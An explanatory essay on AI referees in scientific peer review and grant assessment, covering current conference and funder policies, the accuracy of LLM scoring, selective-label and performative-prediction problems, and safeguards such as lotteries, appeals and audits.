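AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference. Reviewers will see the AI review only after submitting their own, which should make them less likely to copy its mistakes. The AI reviews still contain no ratings, for good reason. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test of six OpenAI models on 137 conference papers. Four models accepted nearly all of the papers and the other two accepted about two thirds, although the conference had accepted less than a quarter. Newer models may be stricter, but a conference would need to check that before using their ratings.

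*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) sets out two policies for reviewers at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One bans the use of language models in reviewing, and the other allows reviewers to use them for tasks such as understanding a paper. Some of the conference's reviewers are reciprocal reviewers, who review in return for having their own papers considered. According to *AI's latest casualty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the conference caught about 500 of these reviewers breaking the ban and rejected about the same number of submissions as a penalty.

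Large journal publishers, including Elsevier and Springer Nature, have told reviewers not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools. Such rules are hard to enforce. Verma cites a survey in which more than half of researchers said they had used AI while reviewing.

### What funders allow

Funders are generally stricter than conferences. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) bans reviewers from using generative AI to analyse or criticise grant applications. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* explains that the ban protects confidentiality, because nobody can guarantee where an AI tool will send or store an application. NIH (2026) restated the ban in May and reminded applicants that each principal investigator may submit only six applications a year, a limit it introduced partly because of AI-generated applications.

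The Australian Research Council lets assessors use AI to tidy the grammar and formatting of their reports but not to form an opinion of an application, according to Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council*. The European Commission, which funds the European Research Council, advised researchers in 2024 against substantial use of generative AI in evaluating proposals. China's National Natural Science Foundation has used AI to help choose which experts review a proposal.

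A confidentiality rule restricts reviewers more than it restricts the funder, because the funder could run a model on its own computers. British funders have begun to address this gap. Their *Funders joint statement* (Research Funders Policy Group, 2023), revised in June 2026, still forbids reviewers from entering confidential applications into generative AI tools, but now also covers the funders' own use of AI.

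One of those funders, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), wants to cut application processing time by at least half by 2031. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, says competition has grown partly because AI makes applications easier to write and partly because money is tighter. In September, UKRI (2026) announced eight measures, including a trial that will compare AI assessments of past applications with UKRI's actual decisions. UKRI promises to keep human judgement central to every decision.

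A retrospective trial is a safe way to begin, since no one can lose a grant because of it. But it tests whether an AI referee agrees with past panels, and the referee may agree because it shares their prejudices. The trial also can't show whether the rejected projects would have succeeded.

### When triage became the decision

CRANE, a cybersecurity research network that UKRI funds, went further when it invited proposals in June 2026 for pilot projects of up to £50,000 each. CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI tools in the initial assessment, that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that its award panel would make the final ranking decisions. The research topics it invited included how to avoid automation bias and keep meaningful human control.

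Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals before anyone read them. Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would reassess every application.

The panel could still have made every final ranking decision, as CRANE had promised, but only among the proposals that the AI had let through. A better test of whether an AI referee only advises is whether a person examines each piece of work and is free to reach the opposite verdict. By that test, AAAI's referee is an adviser, while CRANE's decided which proposals the panel could consider.

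There is little public evidence that AI is ready for this kind of triage. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) used six small open models to score 2,267 British grant applications. The best model's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the panel members' average scores. A funder that used scores this weak to discard the lower-scoring half of proposals would lose about 40% of those the panel would have placed in its top fifth, compared with 50% if it discarded half at random. Yusuf suggests that such scores might still help identify the weakest proposals for early rejection, a much smaller group than half. CRANE may have used a better model, and the strongest current models would probably do better, but a funder should check how well a model performs before using it to reject applicants.

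### What a cutoff costs

The competition to predict replications shows how a cutoff might affect published claims. In the third round, 46% of the claims replicated. The Center for Open Science reported that 61% of claims in the top fifth of scores replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. Here is what those rates would mean for 1,000 claims.

| Position by score | Claims | Would replicate | Would not replicate |
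|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 200 | 122 | 78 |
| Middle three fifths | 600 | 280 | 320 |
| Bottom fifth | 200 | 58 | 142 |

A journal that rejected the 200 lowest-scoring claims, the bottom fifth, would discard 58 that would replicate. If it accepted the top fifth without further review, it would admit 78 that wouldn't. The score does help, since rejecting 200 claims at random would discard 92 that would replicate, and accepting 200 at random would admit 108 that wouldn't. But 47% of the middle 600 would replicate, almost the same as the rate for the whole group, so an editor learns very little from a middling score.

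Rejecting the bottom fifth keeps out 142 claims that would fail and loses 58 that would hold up. This is worthwhile only if losing a sound claim does less than about 2.4 times as much harm as publishing an unsound one. A journal that doctors consult for treatment advice might accept that tradeoff. A journal of exploratory research might not, because other scientists can correct a published false claim but can't build on a true one they never see.

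The real tradeoff could be better or worse than this, because the rates come from only 41 claims and from each team's best set of scores. The claims had also already passed peer review, and a journal's unreviewed submissions might replicate less often.

### The mistakes that nobody sees

A journal that rejects papers on the basis of a credibility score may never learn whether those papers were reliable, just as a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid their loans. Computer scientists call this problem selective labels.

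Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claims come from diary studies, and the AI referee gives them all a score of 0.2 although 60% would replicate. The journal rejects them. Replication teams mostly test published findings, so they never test these, and the referee's record contains only the claims the journal accepted. Its scores for those claims may be well calibrated, but retraining won't fix the mistake because the new outcomes include no diary studies.

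Some rejected papers are published elsewhere, and somebody may then test their findings. This is less likely if the next journal uses the same AI referee. Rejected grant proposals are harder to check because the research usually never happens.

Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, give the example of a researcher who wants to study how AI news systems serve a language with few speakers. She has no dataset, agreed measures or partner in the news business. A rival studying an English-language system has all three, so a panel could reasonably call the rival's project more feasible. If panels keep deciding this way, the smaller language will stay poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. An AI referee trained on past awards could learn the same preference, and its record would look good because the projects it favoured were usually completed.

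### Scores that make themselves true

A credibility score can also change the outcome that it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020.

Suppose a funder is replicating findings like the study-plan result, where the true effect is 1.8 points. It pays for 800 students if the AI referee's score is above 0.5 and 120 if it is below. The larger study has an 89% chance of a significant result, and the smaller one has a 23% chance. If the referee scores these findings 0.89, 89% of them replicate, and if it scores them 0.23, 23% do. The referee is perfectly calibrated either way, although the findings are the same.

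Perdomo and colleagues studied what happens when developers keep retraining a model on outcomes that it has influenced. They proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, the model settles on stable predictions if those predictions influence the outcomes weakly enough. But the predictions it settles on may not be the most accurate ones available. In the example, the higher score would be more accurate, with a Brier score of about 0.10 compared with about 0.18 for the lower one, yet retraining would not change the lower score if the referee started with it.

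Someone who looked at the sample sizes would notice the problem, because a failed replication provides little evidence if it had only a 23% chance of success. Funders can prevent this loop by choosing sample sizes without looking at the score. Other loops are harder to prevent. A low score might discourage good researchers from working on a topic, or it might prompt the original authors to collect more data that makes the forecast wrong.

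### Safe questions

A funder that rewards replicability may get more findings that replicate only because researchers choose safer questions. Suppose it can support ten projects. Each safe project has a 90% chance of producing a finding that replicates, which would be worth one unit of value. Each risky project has a 25% chance, but its finding would be worth eight units. Ten safe projects would produce nine units on average, and ten risky ones would produce 20. A funder judged on its replication rate would still choose the safe projects, because their expected rate is 90% rather than 25%.

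False findings also do harm, since other people waste time on them. In this example, the risky projects remain the better choice unless each false finding does more than about 1.7 units of harm. Where policymakers or doctors act on findings quickly, the harm could easily be greater. The right amount of risk therefore varies by field, and a replicability score can't show what it is.

Rewarding replicability would not ensure the other kinds of repeatability, because the Center for Open Science found only modest correlations between them. A paper led by Nosek, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026, set out a broader standard. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Paper Offers Framework for Assessing Trustworthiness of Scientific Research* lists the standard's seven components. Research should be accountable, open to evaluation, actually evaluated and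 well formulated. It should also control bias, reduce error and make only claims the evidence warrants.

An AI referee could help apply several of these standards, for example by finding errors and overstated claims. But accountability depends largely on the people and institutions behind the research. A study could also meet all seven standards and answer a question that hardly matters, so funders would still need to judge importance separately.

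### Credibility as a political tool

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science". It directs US federal agencies to favour research with qualities such as reproducibility, transparency and unbiased peer review, and it gives senior political appointees a role in enforcing this. Its defenders, including Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, argue that higher standards will restore public trust. In their favour, scientists had been asking for many of the same practices for years.

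Nosek has spent much of his career promoting those practices, but he objects to the order. He told Brown that it treats good principles as a checklist, and that almost no research would inform decisions if every study had to meet every item. SCORE's results suggest he is right that such a rule would exclude most research. About 74% of the papers it tested reproduced at least approximately, 49% replicated, and 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion. If the three tests were independent, a typical paper would have about a 27% chance of passing them all, even without counting the requirements on conflicts of interest and peer review.

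Nosek worries most that scientific evidence will have to meet a very high standard while other grounds for a decision face "no standards at all". An official who dismisses an imperfect study still has to decide, and may fall back on ideology or intuition. Nosek fears that people in power will apply the high standard only to findings they dislike, though he wouldn't mind one that applied to everything.

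The order's defenders could reply that a list of principles need not be a checklist, and that any standard can be misused. Much depends on how agencies apply the principles. AI referees make selective use easier, because an official could have one search every study behind an unwelcome regulation for flaws, but not the studies on the other side. The audit of Saez and Zucman had the same weakness, since it offered no comparison with economists who disagreed with them. An agency that wants to show good faith could commit to a referee, instructions and a threshold in advance, then apply them to all the evidence on a question.

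Getting rid of scores has political risks too. NIH panels score applications, and NIH's institutes have often used a cutoff called a payline to decide which to fund. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) criticizes paylines for putting too much emphasis on the numbers. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS, 2026) opposes a proposal to stop reporting the scores altogether. Even if scores don't decide funding, reporting them makes it easier to notice when officials pass over a highly rated application and to ask them why.

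### Safeguards for authors and applicants

One way to limit the harm is to have AI comment on the reviews while people judge the papers. The ICLR conference tested this in 2025 by randomly choosing reviews to receive AI feedback. According to CSPaper's *AAAI First to Pilots AI-Assisted Peer Review, Stirring Global Academia*, 26.6% of reviewers revised their reviews in response, and blind graders judged 89% of the edits to be improvements. Acceptance rates didn't detectably change. This is some of the best evidence for any safeguard because the feedback was randomised. It shows that the reviews improved, but the decisions may not have.

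Another safeguard is to require two dissimilar AI referees to agree before rejecting anything. Suppose both are as good as the round-three forecasters and their mistakes are independent. About 45 of the 1,000 claims would fall in the bottom fifth for both, and the journal would reject seven claims that would replicate, instead of 58 with one referee. But it would also reject only 37 of the claims that wouldn't replicate, compared with 142, so people would have more left to review. If the second referee always gave the same scores as the first, the journal would still reject all 58 claims that would replicate.

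In a partial lottery, a funder accepts the clearly best proposals, rejects the clearly worst and draws lots for those in between. The British Academy began using one for its small research grants in 2022. Decisions near a cutoff are often close to random even without a lottery. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* simulates the 2027 conference from its first-round human ratings and finds that a second set of reviewers would accept only 47% of the papers the first set accepted, while random selection would accept 32% of them. About a fifth of the simulated papers tied at the cutoff.

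Drawing lots among such papers would therefore lose little accuracy, and it would give unusual work a chance that did not depend on a shared referee's ranking of it. It would also help researchers test the referee. Lottery winners and losers differ only by luck, so later differences between them show the effect of the award. Because the winners are a random sample of the middle group, their results also show how well the scores predicted success within it. The clearly worst proposals would still go untested unless the funder included a few in the draw.

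Authors also need to know when an AI referee has influenced a decision, and they need a way to challenge it. CRANE's applicants got a second assessment only after a public outcry. AAAI's rules for 2027 let authors read the AI review, but they can respond to it only if their paper survives the first phase. Authors rejected in that phase have no reply, even though a wrong AI criticism does the most damage when it contributes to a rejection.

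Authors can appeal much more effectively against a specific criticism than against a score of 0.3 with no explanation. Appeals also take up some of the time the AI saved, and confident or well-connected authors may be more likely to make them. So journals shouldn't rely on appeals to find out how often their AI referee is wrong.

### Auditing the rejections

The most direct way to expose hidden mistakes is to replicate a random sample of claims, including some that the referee rejected. Holzmeister and colleagues came closest to this with their decision market. They replicated the 12 experiments with the lowest prices, and four held up.

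An audit that estimated the replication rate of rejected claims to within about ten percentage points would take around 80 replications. At $50,000 each, as in the policymaker's example, that would cost $4 million. A single journal couldn't afford that, but a large funder or a group of journals might, particularly if they shared one referee. The audit would need repeating when the model changed or when authors learned to tailor their papers to the model.

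Checkers are much easier to audit than forecasters. If a journal rejects papers because an AI referee reports serious errors in them, it can ask specialists to examine a random sample of 80 of those papers. This would measure the false-alarm rate, which most tests of checkers leave out. The specialists shouldn't see the AI's verdict first, and they should also examine some papers that the AI passed.

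### Where to spend a replication budget

A credibility score may be most useful for deciding what to test next. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the organisers' paper on the competition, suggests that cheap forecasts could be used to direct resources towards claims that are "important but uncertain". A small calculation shows why a claim should be both.

Suppose someone will act on a claim if it seems worthwhile. Acting gains G if the claim is sound and loses L if it isn't, and p is the probability that it is sound. A decisive replication is worth

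the smaller of p × G and (1 − p) × L

A replication saves someone who would otherwise have acted from the loss if the claim is unsound, and lets someone who wouldn't have acted get the gain if it is sound. In the earlier study-plan example, the gain G was $2 million, the loss L was $1 million and the probability p that the claim was sound was 0.73. Those figures favoured acting even without a replication, so the replication was worth 0.27 × $1 million, or $270,000, well above its $50,000 cost.

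The table compares four claims for which G and L are equal.

| Possible gain or loss | Probability that the claim is sound | Value of a decisive replication |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.95 | $500,000 |
| $10 million | 0.50 | $5 million |
| $10 million | 0.05 | $500,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.50 | $50,000 |

When the same amount is at stake, testing the claim with even odds of being right is worth ten times as much as testing one that is almost certainly right or wrong. But uncertainty alone doesn't make a test worthwhile, and at $50,000 the last replication would only break even. When G and L differ, testing is most valuable at a probability other than 0.50. For the study-plan programme, that probability is about 0.33.

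This use of a score is also safer than a cutoff. If the AI referee wrongly gives a claim 0.50, the funder pays for an unnecessary replication, and the result corrects the mistake. Overconfidence is more dangerous. If a $10 million claim scores 0.95 when its real chance is 0.60, the replication is worth $4 million, but the funder thinks it is worth only $500,000 and may never run it. The funder should therefore keep some of the budget for replicating claims chosen at random, including those with very high and very low scores.

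The referee also supplies only p, so somebody still has to estimate G and L. That requires knowing who would act on the finding and what would happen if it were wrong. Replicability forecasters aren't built to estimate that, and someone who runs a school or clinic may know more about it than the people who usually referee papers.
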